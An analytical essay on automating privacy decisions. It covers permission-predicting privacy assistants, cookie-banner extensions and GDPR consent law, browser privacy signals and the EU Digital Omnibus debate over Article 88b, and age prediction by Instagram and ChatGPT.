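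The classifier's confidence often indicated whether a prediction was reliable. In one test, it was confident about roughly nine in ten decisions and got 96.2% of those right, but only 72% of the rest. This supports a design that asks the user when the software is unsure, but that design does not work for everyone. Even after 12 answers, the classifier made some low-confidence predictions for ten participants, and its median accuracy for them was only 60%. The researchers suggest either limiting how many questions these people are asked and accepting more errors, or going back to asking on first use. The first option spares them interruptions, but it leaves more decisions to the software for the people whose choices it predicts least accurately.

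Another reason for caution about all these percentages is that the participants knew their answers would not affect their apps. People might refuse less often if a refusal stopped an app from working. A follow-up study, *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues, 2018), reports that a contextual permission system reduced the error rate by 75% when 37 people had it on their phones during normal use. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the benefit did not depend only on participants in the earlier study being able to refuse without consequences.

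These classifiers are simple by today's standards, so their accuracy does not show what current software could achieve. Better software would not solve the problem that people change their minds and answer some questions without much thought.

### One thousand requests

If a hypothetical assistant predicts what its user wants with 95% accuracy and answers 1,000 permission requests itself, it makes 50 mistakes. Wijesekera and colleagues found that 54% of their classifier's mistakes allowed an app to access data the user would have withheld, and 46% denied access the user would have allowed. In the same proportions, the assistant would wrongly grant 27 requests and wrongly deny 23.

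Now the assistant sends the user the 100 requests it is least sure about. If it would have got 72 of them right, as the 2017 figures suggest, those 100 requests contain 28 of its 50 mistakes. A user who answers carefully prevents all 28, which leaves 22 mistakes in the other 900 requests, about 12 wrong grants and 10 wrong denials. Her answers more than halve the errors, although 72 of them match what the assistant would have chosen anyway.

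The benefit depends on whether the software's uncertain decisions are the ones it would get wrong. If its mistakes were spread evenly over all 1,000 requests, her 100 answers would prevent only five. The benefit also depends on how she answers. In the 2017 study, people wanted to refuse 60% of requests. If that holds for these 100 and she taps "allow" every time to get rid of the question, she wrongly allows 60, and the total number of mistakes rises to 82. Asking her reduces errors only if she gets fewer than 28 of the 100 wrong.

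| How the assistant treats the 100 least certain requests | Questions for the user | Wrong grants | Wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| It answers them itself | 0 | 27 | 23 |
| It asks, and she answers carefully | 100 | 12 | 10 |
| It asks, and she always taps "allow" | 100 | 72 | 10 |
| It refuses them all without asking | 0 | 12 | 50 |

The last row of the table shows more mistakes than the first, but a cautious user might still prefer it. As Wijesekera and colleagues note, she can withhold data now and grant access later, but she cannot take back data an app has already received. Even a request for erasure helps only if she knows that the app has the data and if the developer has not passed it on.

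A wrongly granted permission is also harder to notice than a wrongly refused one. If the assistant wrongly refuses a map app access to a user's location, the map stops working and she changes the setting, but nothing on the screen changes if it wrongly gives her location to a game.

Wrong denials can still be serious. An app that detects falls cannot call for help if the assistant has cut off its access to the motion sensor, and granting access the next day is too late for someone who has already fallen. Morel and colleagues think privacy assistants are usually not "high-risk" systems under the EU's AI Act, but they mention permissions for safety-critical apps as a possible exception.

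An assistant can take into account how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the user would allow a request, and suppose she considers a wrong grant *k* times as bad as a wrong denial. The expected harm is then *k*(1 − *p*) for granting and *p* for refusing, so the assistant should grant only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). For someone who considers a wrong grant nine times as bad, *p* must be above 90%. For the fall detector, *k* might be far below one, and the assistant should grant access even when it is quite unsure. Wijesekera and colleagues instead counted any decision with a probability above 60% as confident, whether it was a grant or a denial, although they recognised that wrong grants are probably worse for people.

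The 100 questions also pose a practical problem. At one request every six seconds, 1,000 requests arrive in 100 minutes, so the user would have to answer a question every minute. The assistant therefore has to combine similar requests, for instance by asking once whether the weather app may use her location while the app is out of sight. If it combines too many, it repeats the error of asking on first use and applies her answer to situations she didn't have in mind.

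### Learning from careless clicks and from silence

People who repeatedly see the same kind of question tend to stop reading it and press whatever makes it go away, which researchers call habituation. An assistant that learns from those clicks will treat them as preferences, so they affect more than the decision at hand.

If a user has tapped "allow" on 95 of her last 100 prompts, a program that always predicts "allow" scores 95%, but its predictions may not reflect what she wants. The same doubt applies to the consistent half of the participants in the 2017 study. Some probably had firm views, and others may have stopped thinking about the questions. One prompt a day makes habituation unlikely but does not rule it out, and Wijesekera and colleagues warn that asking repeatedly about the same combination of app and data could make the answers less reliable.

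Morel and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on past behaviour can create a feedback loop that reinforces the same decisions. For example, an assistant might give a shopping app access to a user's contacts, and she might leave the setting unchanged because she doesn't notice it. If the assistant treats the unchanged setting as approval, it becomes more likely to give the next shopping app the same access without asking her.

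Learning from users' corrections probably pushes assistants towards sharing more. Users notice and correct a wrongly denied permission because something stops working, but they rarely notice a wrongly granted one. Even if an assistant makes both mistakes equally often, it will therefore receive many more corrections towards sharing than against it.

Designers can reduce the problem by training the assistant only on choices the user made herself, and by occasionally asking her about a decision it was confident about. They can also show her what it has done. Wijesekera and colleagues proposed a panel where users could review the software's decisions and change the rule behind a bad one. The panel would help most if it listed the grants first, since the user has probably already noticed the denials.

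### What people say they would delegate

Connected devices strengthen the case for delegation. Many have no screen that could show a permission request, and they often belong to someone else. A visitor to an office may pass a dozen cameras and sensors before reaching the lift.

Colnago and colleagues (2020), in *Informing the Design of a Personalized Privacy Assistant for the Internet of Things*, interviewed 17 people about three versions of an assistant for connected devices. One only notified users about nearby data collection, one also recommended a choice, and one decided for them. Participants weighed their wish for control against the fear of being overwhelmed by notifications, and they differed in how many decisions they wanted the assistant to make. The sample is too small to show how common these views are.

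*Decide Yourself or Delegate* (Marky, Stöver and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,126 people about how much a privacy assistant should decide for them, using 18 scenarios set in private places such as a friend's home. When there were few decisions to make, the degree of automation people wanted varied with their privacy profile. When there was more than one decision an hour, they preferred an assistant that acted entirely on its own.

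That threshold is very low compared with a phone that receives a request every six seconds. It suggests that people accept full automation because the alternative is unbearable, which is a weaker endorsement than trusting the software. Participants were also judging imagined situations, and someone who is happy to delegate in a survey might feel differently after her assistant has let a friend's smart speaker record her. Still, the finding counts against any design that tries to give users control by asking them to confirm everything.

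A proposal called "data in escrow" aims to avoid both constant questions and silent sharing. A device may record data, but nobody may use them until the person has had time to object. Her assistant could show her one summary in the evening, and she could refuse any entries she disliked before anyone saw the data. She could therefore undo many wrongly granted permissions that would otherwise lead to irreversible disclosures.

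Morel and Fischer-Hübner list data in escrow under fully automated consent, but a device owner who needs consent cannot legally treat a person's silence as agreement. Escrow fits better where the owner relies on legitimate interests, because the person then has a right to object and the delay gives her time to do so before the data do any harm. However, holding the data during the delay is itself processing, and a breach could expose recordings that she was about to refuse.

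An assistant's power to enforce a user's choices also depends on whose device it is. On the user's own phone, it can enforce a refusal through a permission setting. In a friend's home, a refusal is usually only a preference, which the owner or manufacturer of a smart speaker may ignore even if the assistant has predicted the user's wishes accurately.

Morel and colleagues mention a campus assistant by Das and colleagues that only let people opt out of facial recognition, so the system included them by default. A smart-home design by Shanmugarasa and colleagues gives residents much more control. It runs on a small device in the home and lets them decide whether to share data based on who wants it, what type it is, what it will be used for, and whether the recipient may share it further.

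### Four marks of control

Most research on these assistants has tried to predict users' choices, and much less has examined what users can do about the predictions. Morel and colleagues rate the systems they reviewed on four criteria for user control, derived partly from the GDPR's conditions for consent. An assistant is *informed* if it tells the user at least something about the type of data, the purpose or the recipient. It is *semi-automated* if the user confirms each decision, *specific* if the user can decide separately about different data, purposes and recipients, and *revocable* if the user can later withdraw a decision through the assistant.

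The ratings below come from the review's preprint, *SoK: A Classification for AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants*, which covers 39 papers and rates 24 of the systems. The other 15 have no ratings, often because the paper describes a model that nobody had built into a working tool.

| Mark | Yes | Partly or unclear | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| Semi-automated | 16 | 4 | 4 |
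| Specific | 19 | 1 | 4 |
| Revocable | 2 | 0 | 22 |

Only two systems have all four marks: the one Liu and colleagues tested in 2016 and the one Wijesekera and colleagues tested in 2018. Even these tell the user less than she would need for valid consent. The first gives the type of data and the purpose, and the second gives the type of data and the recipient. Nine of the 13 "informed" systems give only the type of data, so a user would learn that an app is requesting her location but not why.

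The review's low figure for revocation counts only what a user can do inside the assistant. On a phone, she can nearly always withdraw a permission in the system settings, but this is of limited use if she doesn't know what the assistant has decided. She would have to look through 100 or more settings to find the one it got wrong, which is the work she installed it to avoid. The assistant could also grant the permission again if it doesn't detect that she withdrew it.

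In 2023, Morel and Fischer-Hübner classified the dynamic granting of permissions as fully automated, while the preprint rates Wijesekera and colleagues' 2018 system as semi-automated. Both labels can be defended, since the user decides the uncertain requests and the software decides the rest. The label matters less for the user's control than how many requests she never sees and whether she can look them up later.

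The marks don't cover whether the user can refuse consent without losing the app, although the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. They also don't cover whether she can see and correct the profile that the assistant has assigned to her. If the assistant has grouped her with people who share everything because of three hasty answers, correcting individual settings won't change that profile, and the assistant will make the same recommendation for the next app.

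There is little strong evidence that these systems work for real users. The preprint found 16 papers with a user study and rated 12 of those studies low or very low as evidence of cause and effect. The published review, which added two papers after an update in early 2025, counts 15 suitable studies and rates nine of them low or very low. Both versions rate only two as high, the 2016 study by Liu and colleagues and one by Baarslag and colleagues on an agent that negotiates permissions. The review calls Liu and colleagues' experiment "large-scale", although it had only 72 participants, which indicates that the other studies are small.

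The papers also used "accuracy" to mean different things. Some counted correctly predicted choices, while others counted detected leaks or recommendations that users found acceptable. An assistant with 90% accuracy in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than one with 80% in another.

Explanations are even rarer, with only one of the 41 papers dealing explicitly with explaining the software's decisions to the user. Eight use prediction methods that a person could in principle follow, such as decision trees, but a user would still need someone to translate the tree into a reason. For the weather app, a useful reason could be "You usually allow location for apps that are on the screen," because the user could immediately tell whether that was true.

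Four of the papers mention legal questions, but none presents an assistant designed to handle consent as the GDPR defines it. In one, Mendes and colleagues acknowledge that an automatic answer to a permission request might not be legal consent. Morel and colleagues recommend that future assistants help people exercise their other rights, such as access and objection. That would be a better use of the technology in one respect, because Article 21(5) expressly allows people to object by automated means. The review found no personalised assistant for web browsers, where people face consent requests most often, and only one built on a large language model.

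### What the assistant learns about its user

An assistant has to collect a lot of data about people to predict what they want to keep private. Wijesekera and colleagues' 2017 software recorded how often participants visited websites, how long they spent on calls, how they unlocked their phones, and which apps they were using when another app requested data. Morel and Fischer-Hübner point out that profiling people's privacy preferences can itself be sensitive. A record that someone refuses to share her location every Tuesday afternoon could suggest a regular visit to a clinic, even if the record contains no address.

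Where the assistant runs therefore matters. Many of the reviewed assistants send the user's data to a central server, so she has to trust the operator not to use it for anything else. The operator may also have an interest in her choices. If it earns money from advertising, it could lower the assistant's probability threshold for granting a request from 90% to 70%, and the user would see only that a few more apps had access to her data.

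A company that runs an assistant on its own servers will usually be a controller, so it has to tell the user what it collects and give her access to her data, including her profile, whether or not its decisions fall under Article 22. The preprint notes that if she runs the assistant on her own phone for private purposes, the GDPR's household exemption for purely personal activities may apply. She would then have fewer rights in relation to the assistant, but she would need them less because no one else holds the profile. The apps that receive her data would still have to comply with the GDPR.

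Federated learning is an intermediate design that keeps the raw records on the phone. Each phone trains its own copy of the model and sends only the resulting numerical weights to a server, which averages them and returns the improved model. One of the reviewed assistants, by Brandão and colleagues, works this way. An attacker may still be able to work out from the weights whether a particular person's data were used to train the model. Adding random noise makes such attacks harder but can make the predictions worse.

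Wijesekera and colleagues' original design sent a server only scaled figures showing how far a user's behaviour differed from the average. They added that the phone could do the training itself while charging at night. According to Morel and colleagues, the 2018 study found that a model trained offline was still almost 95% accurate. A user can therefore get most of the benefit without giving a company a record of everything she wanted to hide, though she then has to protect that record on her own phone.

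## Cookie banners: tools that answer them and browser signals that replace them

The tools people use against cookie banners are much simpler than the assistants on phones. They follow fixed rules and predict nothing, so accuracy is less of a concern. The harder problem is legal, because a click on a banner is supposed to be the user's consent, and it is doubtful whether software can consent for her.

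### What three tools do with a banner

The browser extension "I don't care about cookies" hides most cookie banners. When a website won't work until the visitor answers, the extension accepts either all cookies or only the necessary ones for her, whichever is easier to program. When it only hides the banner, the visitor has not answered, so the site must treat her as not having consented, but she can't easily tell whether it does.

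Researchers at Aarhus University developed Consent-O-Matic, a browser extension whose users choose once whether to allow each of a handful of purposes, such as analytics and ad selection. Many websites buy their banners from a few suppliers, and the extension contains instructions for each supplier's design. When it recognises a banner, it opens the settings, sets each switch to match the user's choices and saves the result. It leaves other banners to the user. Every purpose is off by default, so the extension refuses consent unless the user changes the settings. If she turns analytics on, it also consents to analytics for her on sites she has not yet visited.

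Mozilla's browser Firefox has had two modes for answering cookie banners. In the first, it refuses cookies where it can, either by clicking the "reject" button or by storing in advance the cookie the site would use to record a refusal. If it can't do either, it leaves the banner alone. In the second mode, it accepts cookies when it can't refuse them. Mozilla chose the first mode when it began turning the feature on for private windows in Germany in late 2023.

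Suppose a Firefox user comes across 100 banners. The browser can refuse on 70, finds only an "accept" button on 20 and does not recognise the other ten. In reject-only mode, it leaves her 30 banners to answer. In the other mode, it also accepts on the 20 and leaves her ten. She saves 20 clicks, but the 20 sites that may now track her are the ones that made refusing hardest. If many people used this mode, a site would gain by removing its "reject" button. Morel and Fischer-Hübner cite an EDPB task force report for the view that a banner without a "reject" button on its first layer does not produce valid consent, so even if she had clicked "accept" herself on those 20 sites, her consent would probably have been invalid.

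All three tools depend on rules that their makers maintain, and an update or a sale can change what a tool does without any new choice by the user. The security company Avast bought "I don't care about cookies" in 2022, and other programmers then released a separate version called "I still don't care about cookies". Someone who relies on such a tool should check occasionally whether it still refuses consent.

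### Planet49 and the pre-ticked box

The leading judgment on consent to cookies is Planet49 (C-673/17), which the Court of Justice decided in October 2019. Planet49 ran an online lottery in Germany, and its entry page had two checkboxes. The first, which entrants had to tick to take part, allowed sponsors to contact them. The second, which Planet49 had already ticked but entrants could untick, allowed an analytics service to set cookies, track them across websites and show them advertising based on their interests. The consumer federation vzbv sued.

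The Court held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not valid consent under either the old directive or the GDPR, because consent requires active behaviour. An entrant who leaves the tick in place may not have read the text or even noticed the box, so nobody can establish objectively whether she agreed. The Court added that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to cookies either, because consent must relate specifically to the processing in question. It also required sites to tell users how long cookies last and whether third parties can access them.

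Planet49 does not settle whether a user validly consents through an extension that accepts cookies for her, because she did something active when she installed it. But installing it concerned banners in general. When the extension later accepts cookies on a recipe website, she does not know what the site asked for, which companies will receive her data or how long they will keep the cookies. The lottery entrant in that case could have read the text beside the box, whereas the extension's user may never see the banner. Her consent is therefore neither specific nor informed, even if installing the extension counts as an affirmative act.

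Under Article 7, the site has to prove that the user consented. Its log will show a click on "accept all" at 20:14, but a click by an extension can look exactly like a click by a person. The site may therefore unknowingly track the user without valid consent, and she has little chance of finding out. Her right to withdraw consent doesn't help much if she has no list of the sites where the extension accepted cookies.

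### Why software can refuse more easily

The law requires much less for refusing cookies than for accepting them. A refusal does not have to be specific or informed, and nobody has to prove that it came from an affirmative act. The ePrivacy Directive forbids sites to use non-essential cookies without consent, so a visitor who does not respond to a banner is already protected. When Consent-O-Matic refuses for her, the site's legal position does not change. A mistaken refusal is also easier to undo than a mistaken acceptance, as with phone permissions.

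Besides asking for consent, some banners list purposes that companies pursue on the ground of legitimate interests, with switches that let the user object. Software that moves those switches exercises the user's right to object, as Article 21(5) allows. A standard automated message is enough to object to direct marketing, but other objections need grounds particular to the user, which a switch doesn't convey. A company could argue that such an objection is incomplete, though the argument is weak if the company provided the switch.

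Morel and Fischer-Hübner conclude that fully automated privacy decisions almost always conflict with the law and that only partial automation seems acceptable. That is right for consent but too broad for refusal. Their table mentions Article 21(5) only under semi-automated refusal, but Article 21(5) doesn't require the person to confirm each objection.

### Is one careful choice better than hundreds of clicks?

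Defenders of automated acceptance can reply that the law puts the form of consent above its substance if it counts hurried clicks but not a considered setting. The GDPR defines consent as an indication of a person's wishes, and someone who spends ten minutes deciding to accept analytics but not advertising has indicated her wishes better than someone who clicks "accept all" 300 times to get to the page.

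There is good evidence that the clicks express little. *Breaking the Illusion* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used software to search 5,823 websites and analyse 3,598 web forms, such as newsletter sign-ups and requests for product demonstrations. It found violations on 94.1% of the forms that asked for consent. On a magazine's waiting list, for example, ticking the box meant opting out of promotional emails, so a visitor who left it empty agreed to receive them. These forms were not cookie banners, but people presumably pay more attention when filling in a form than when dismissing a banner.

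The GDPR also partly supports the reply. Recital 32 mentions "choosing technical settings" as one way to consent, so a deliberate choice in a browser can be an affirmative act. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines also accept browser settings in principle, but they require separate consent for each purpose and information that names the controllers.

The reply fails on that last condition. A user who decides today to accept analytics cannot name the companies whose sites she will first visit next year, or know what they will mean by "analytics". Choosing carefully makes the setting reflect her general attitude more accurately, but it tells her nothing about a particular request. A setting limited to one known site, such as "my newspaper may count my visits", comes much closer to valid consent, and software could reasonably send that answer each time she returns.

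The argument also supports refusal more than acceptance. A person can refuse all advertising companies without needing to know who they are. And if hurried clicks are poor evidence of people's wishes, they should not count as consent, but that doesn't show that a general setting should count as consent.

### From P3P to Global Privacy Control

Tools like Consent-O-Matic answer banners that websites designed. A privacy signal would make the banner unnecessary, because the browser would send the user's choice in a form that every site can read. Engineers have tried to create such a signal for more than twenty years.

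P3P, an early standard for comparing a user's preferences with a site's policy, required work from websites that gained nothing from it. Microsoft created an incentive by having Internet Explorer block some cookies from sites without a suitable policy. Many sites then published policies that satisfied the browser but did not describe what they did with data, and no one checked whether the policies were accurate.

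Do Not Track required less of websites, which did not have to publish anything. Some browsers introduced it more than 15 years ago, and the advertising industry ignored it, as Dachwitz (2026) recounts in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners"). In 2012 Microsoft announced that it would turn the signal on by default, and advertisers objected that the signal would then no longer show a user's choice. This objection was serious in the United States, where companies could generally track people who had not opted out. It has less force in the EU, where a site needs consent for tracking and a user who has chosen nothing has not consented.

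Dachwitz adds that the European Parliament tried to make a similar signal binding in the late 2010s, as part of an ePrivacy reform, but failed because of massive industry resistance. In 2023, however, the Regional Court of Berlin ruled in a case vzbv brought against LinkedIn that a Do Not Track signal can be a valid objection under the GDPR. The court barred LinkedIn from telling users that it did not respond to such signals.

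California requires businesses to honour Global Privacy Control. In 2022, the state's attorney general reached a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, partly because the company had ignored the signal. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer a setting that sends such an opt-out signal.

The signal's effect under the GDPR is uncertain. It is an opt-out from the sale or sharing of data, which are categories of Californian law, so a European site has to work out which of its processing the signal covers. The Berlin judgment suggests that a court could treat it as an objection, most easily where the site uses data for direct marketing. But even a site that honours the signal may still show a banner, because no EU rule forbids asking someone who has already said no through her browser.

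Under Advanced Data Protection Control, which noyb and researchers at the Vienna University of Economics and Business presented in 2021, a website sends the browser a list of its requests, each with its purpose. The browser displays them in the same form for every site and returns the user's answers. It can also send withdrawals and objections. Because the user answers actual requests, this design could produce specific and informed consent, which neither Do Not Track nor Global Privacy Control can. The major browsers have not adopted it, and websites are not required to send the list.

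Germany tried to promote such tools by creating a legal framework for officially recognised consent-management services, which store a user's answers for individual websites and pass them on. The digital minister at the time, Volker Wissing, then issued an ordinance that allows websites to ignore the answers. By June 2026, Dachwitz reports, the federal data protection commissioner had certified only one service, the browser extension Consenter. Companies have little reason to build such services when websites can disregard them, and websites that earn money from tracking are unlikely to accept the answers voluntarily.

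### What Article 88b would have changed

The European Commission tried to fix the weakness these schemes share. Its Digital Omnibus, which would also amend Article 22, contained two new GDPR articles on cookies. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), Article 88a would have required sites to offer one-click refusal and barred them from asking again for six months after a refusal. Article 88b would have required them to honour choices that browsers and operating systems send in machine-readable form. The Commission exempted media service providers from Article 88b to protect journalism's advertising income.

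In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), a collection of comments from member states, the Dutch government asked for the main provision to be restored and quoted its text. The provision would require websites to let people give consent by automated means, "provided that the conditions for consent laid down in this Regulation are fulfilled". Websites would also have to let people use automated means to decline a request or object to direct marketing.

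A browser could therefore still have refused every request with the same message, but it could have accepted a request only where the user had made a specific and informed choice. The Commission's text also left out withdrawal of consent. The Dutch government proposed adding it, which makes sense because withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

| Scheme | What the user can convey | Must websites comply? |
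|---|---|---|
| P3P | Preferences, which the browser compares with the site's policy | No |
| Do Not Track | A general wish not to be tracked | No specific law requires it, but a Berlin court treated the signal as an objection |
| Global Privacy Control | An opt-out from the sale or sharing of data | Yes in California; uncertain under the GDPR |
| Advanced Data Protection Control | An answer to each request, withdrawals and objections | No duty to support it |
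| Germany's recognised services | Stored answers for individual websites | No |
| Article 88b, as proposed | Consent, refusal, and objection to direct marketing | Yes, except media services |

### The case for the signal and the case against it

Dachwitz describes broad support for privacy signals among researchers and civil society. In an open letter in early June 2026, academics from European universities wrote that the present consent system fails the people it should protect, and that privacy signals were technically feasible. The Dutch government expected a standard signal to benefit companies as well as citizens, because it would reduce the burden of complying with the rules.

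Some supporters also expected the media to benefit. Robin Berjon, a technologist who has worked in digital policy, argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that automated signals would bring "much better digital economics for ad-driven businesses (especially media)". This could happen if, for example, advertisers who can no longer track readers across the web had to pay for space beside good articles. The forecast is plausible, but nobody has yet observed the market under such a rule.

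Google predicted the opposite. According to GDPRLocal's *Cookie Banner Reform Where the EU Digital Omnibus Debate Stands*, the company published a paper arguing that browser signals would substantially reduce online advertising revenue because they would work as a broad rejection of consent to advertising. The Commission and privacy advocates replied that users could still consent site by site and that media outlets were exempt.

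Their answer is only partly convincing. Dachwitz, too, describes the plan as one for managing each website separately, without a blanket refusal. But the wording that the Dutch government quoted would not stop a browser from declining every request as it arrives, and many users would probably choose that. Google may well be right about the effect on revenue. But if consent disappears as soon as refusing becomes easy, it was not a good indication of what people wanted. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, made a similar point when he said that the tracking industry was terrified of consumers being able to simply say no.

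Publishers had a different worry. Digiday wrote that they might lose fewer visitors to consent banners but could lose power if browser and operating-system settings became the main way to control privacy. It compared this with Apple's rule that apps must ask before tracking people, which moved the decision onto a screen that Apple designs. The exemption for media services would not have removed this worry entirely, because a newspaper's advertising partners are often controllers themselves and it is unclear whether they would have shared its exemption.

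The Polish government extended the point to the whole economy, warning that the signal could concentrate consent and data "in the hands of a limited number of major technology providers". This is the best objection to Article 88b. A browser maker would decide how to word the choice, where to put it and what happens if the user never opens the menu. If it also sells advertising, it could present its own services more favourably than its rivals'. But Google, which makes the most widely used browser, lobbied against the plan, presumably because it had more to lose from refusals than to gain from controlling the menu. Lawmakers could have reduced the danger by setting common standards for how browsers present the choice.

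Software companies opposed the plan too. A May 2026 joint industry statement, published by the trade association BSA, listed mandatory "centralized consent" among changes that would create complexity. It objected just as much to exemptions from consent that the signatories considered extremely narrow.

### How the governments came to delete it

At their meeting on 8 June 2026, a majority of the member states' ambassadors wanted to delete the plan for consent in browsers and asked for an economic impact assessment (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU governments' talks on digital simplification rules fail to reach consensus*). The Presidency removed the plan within days. In its note of 11 June, the Council of the EU attributed the removal to thin evidence on economic and human rights effects and to technical challenges. The Council conceded that the plan had been one of the parts of the package meant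 to simplify things for users.

PPC Land reports that the deletion followed intense industry lobbying, in which Google played a central role. The governments' written comments show that they also had their own reasons and disagreed about what should happen next. Denmark was "very supportive" of the deletion. Luxembourg shared the aim of reducing cookie fatigue but thought the issue too complex for the Omnibus. Spain accepted the decision and wanted the Commission to present a new proposal with a proper assessment. Finland called the deletion "a missed opportunity" but was prepared to accept it.

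The Netherlands replied that the Commission had already assessed such mechanisms in 2017 and found them the most suitable solution. Czechia acknowledged that assessment but pointed out that technology had changed significantly since then. Both are right, and they disagree about who should bear the uncertainty. If governments wait for better evidence before adopting Article 88b, users keep a system that almost everyone in the debate considers a failure.

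Germany sent 14 questions that an assessment should answer, most of them about the effects on media, advertising and other businesses. A few concerned users, such as how much a pause between requests would reduce the number of banners people deal with, and whether a short pause makes people less willing to read the banners carefully.

### More exemptions and a four-month wait

The Council's mandate, agreed on 21 October 2026, deletes both of the Commission's articles and keeps the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive. Rijo reports that its two main elements are a list of six purposes for which a site needs no consent and a wait of at least four months before a site can ask again after a refusal. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), writes that the wait also applies after an acceptance.

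The exempt purposes include providing a service, securing the user's device and measuring a site's audience. They also include measuring contextual advertisements, which a site chooses by the content of the page, and limiting how often someone sees them. Czechia and Denmark had asked for an exemption for contextual advertising in June. Exempting such advertising is a sensible way to reduce banners, because it favours advertising that does not require a profile of the reader.

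The exemption for audience measurement is riskier. Spain noted in its comments on the June draft that the exemption covered every website and analytics tool and required only the final statistics to be anonymous. A company could therefore keep the raw records and use them to follow individuals. The draft restricted such reuse in a recital, and Spain wanted the restriction in the article itself, where it would be binding. Denmark, by contrast, welcomed the removal of a requirement to process the data "instantly" and considered sharing anonymous statistics essential for media that need to attract advertisers.

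A browser signal removes the banner by giving the site the user's answer in advance, while an exemption lets the site proceed whatever her answer would be. She might still object afterwards under Article 21, but that right applies only where the site relies on legitimate interests or a public task. The June draft declared the exempt processing lawful in its own right, so a site could argue that it relies on that provision instead, which would leave her with no right to object.

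The four-month wait is easier to assess. Suppose someone regularly visits 60 sites that want to track her and refuses every time. Each site can ask her three times a year, so she may see 180 banners a year. The Commission's six months would have meant 120. Germany wanted three months, which would allow 240, with exceptions that let sites ask even earlier. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. The data protection authorities in France and Italy already recommend that sites wait six months, so the new limit could be shorter than current good practice there.

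The wait also depends on the site recognising a visitor who has refused, which it usually does with a cookie that records the refusal. If she deletes her cookies or browses in private windows, the site treats her as new on her next visit and may ask again. The people who take most care to avoid tracking would therefore benefit least from the limit. A browser signal does not have this problem, because the browser sends it on every visit.

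The European Parliament can still bring the signal back, since it has yet to adopt its position. In early October, its camps were still far apart on the package (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). In September, a coalition of 19 groups asked for Article 88b to return, with signals that bind each controller separately for each purpose (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied*). That would answer the claim that a signal can only be a blanket refusal, and it would bring automated consent closer to what the GDPR requires. It would also require browsers to show people many choices, and if browsers present them all one by one, people will face the same kind of prompts there as they now do on websites.

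## Age prediction that switches accounts to restricted settings

Instagram and ChatGPT can switch an account registered as an adult's to restricted settings when their software estimates that the user is probably under 18. Unlike a browser signal, which communicates a choice the user has made, this change happens without the user choosing it. The user can contest it afterwards, but may have to prove their age to do so.

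Suppose a 19-year-old works as a classroom assistant and gave both services her true date of birth. She posts about school, stays offline during lessons and asks ChatGPT to explain the maths homework she will help with that week. Software that looks for minors could easily mistake her for one.

### What the software looks at

Meta, which owns Instagram, gives few details of how it recognises teenagers. It estimates age from people's activity and reviews reports from other users, according to its *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026). Ortutay (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, lists more specific clues: posts about birthdays or school, the posts a person likes or lingers on, who their friends are, and when they log in. Someone who is offline during school hours is probably of school age, but could also be an adult who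 works in a school.

Meta runs a separate search for children under 13, who may not use Instagram at all. For this search, its software also reads captions and comments for mentions of school grades and, in some countries, scans photos and videos. Ortutay quotes Meta as saying the visual cues included "height or bone structure". In July 2026 Meta issued a correction stating that the software uses no biometric data and recognises only general visual patterns. The wording matters because the GDPR treats biometric data as a special category when a company uses them to identify someone uniquely. Meta deactivates accounts that it believes belong to children under 13, and deletes them unless the owner proves her age. Suspected teenagers keep their accounts but get tighter settings.

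OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists four signals for estimating a ChatGPT user's age: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the "general topics you talk about". This signal is more intimate than the others, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and relationships. Few of them expect those conversations to be used to estimate their age.

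### Which settings change

Instagram moves suspected teenagers to Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact them, what they see and how long they spend on the app. Meta sets the content filter to "13+", and a teenager cannot loosen it without permission from a parent who supervises the account. Those under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any setting. Instagram's *Working with Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (2025) also mentions blocks on live broadcasts and on turning off the filter that hides unwanted images in private messages.

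With the restricted settings on, ChatGPT is more cautious about gore, dangerous viral challenges, extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Since August 2026 these restrictions have been part of a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot in this version must not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings, and that it reminds users more often to take a break. OpenAI shows no advertisements in accounts that it predicts belong to minors.

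The limits on who can contact a person are privacy settings, but most of the other restrictions concern content. The prediction affects an adult's privacy mainly through the data the software analyses and the proof she must supply to reverse a mistake.

### What runs in the EU

Meta introduced Instagram's system in the United States in April 2025 and later extended it to the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. In May 2026, Meta announced that it was extending the system to 27 EU countries. It planned to add Facebook in the EU that June.

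It is less clear whether ChatGPT predicts users' ages in the EU. In January 2026 OpenAI promised age prediction there "in the coming weeks", and in *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* it promised it "soon". The worldwide rollout of ChatGPT for Teens began on 18 August and was due to finish within two weeks. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) described availability as still expanding on 24 August. OpenAI's help page gives no starting date for the EU, but on it OpenAI promises people in Italy that it will stop predicting their age once they have verified it. That promise would be pointless if OpenAI did not predict ages in Italy, so the system is very probably running in at least part of the EU.

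### How an adult gets her settings back

If ChatGPT moves the classroom assistant to the teen version, OpenAI emails her and shows her a prompt to verify her age. She can see her age category in her account settings but cannot edit it. To change it, she has to verify her age through Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country, and in Italy it may ask for both. She may cover the document's number, but her name, date of birth and photograph must be visible. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

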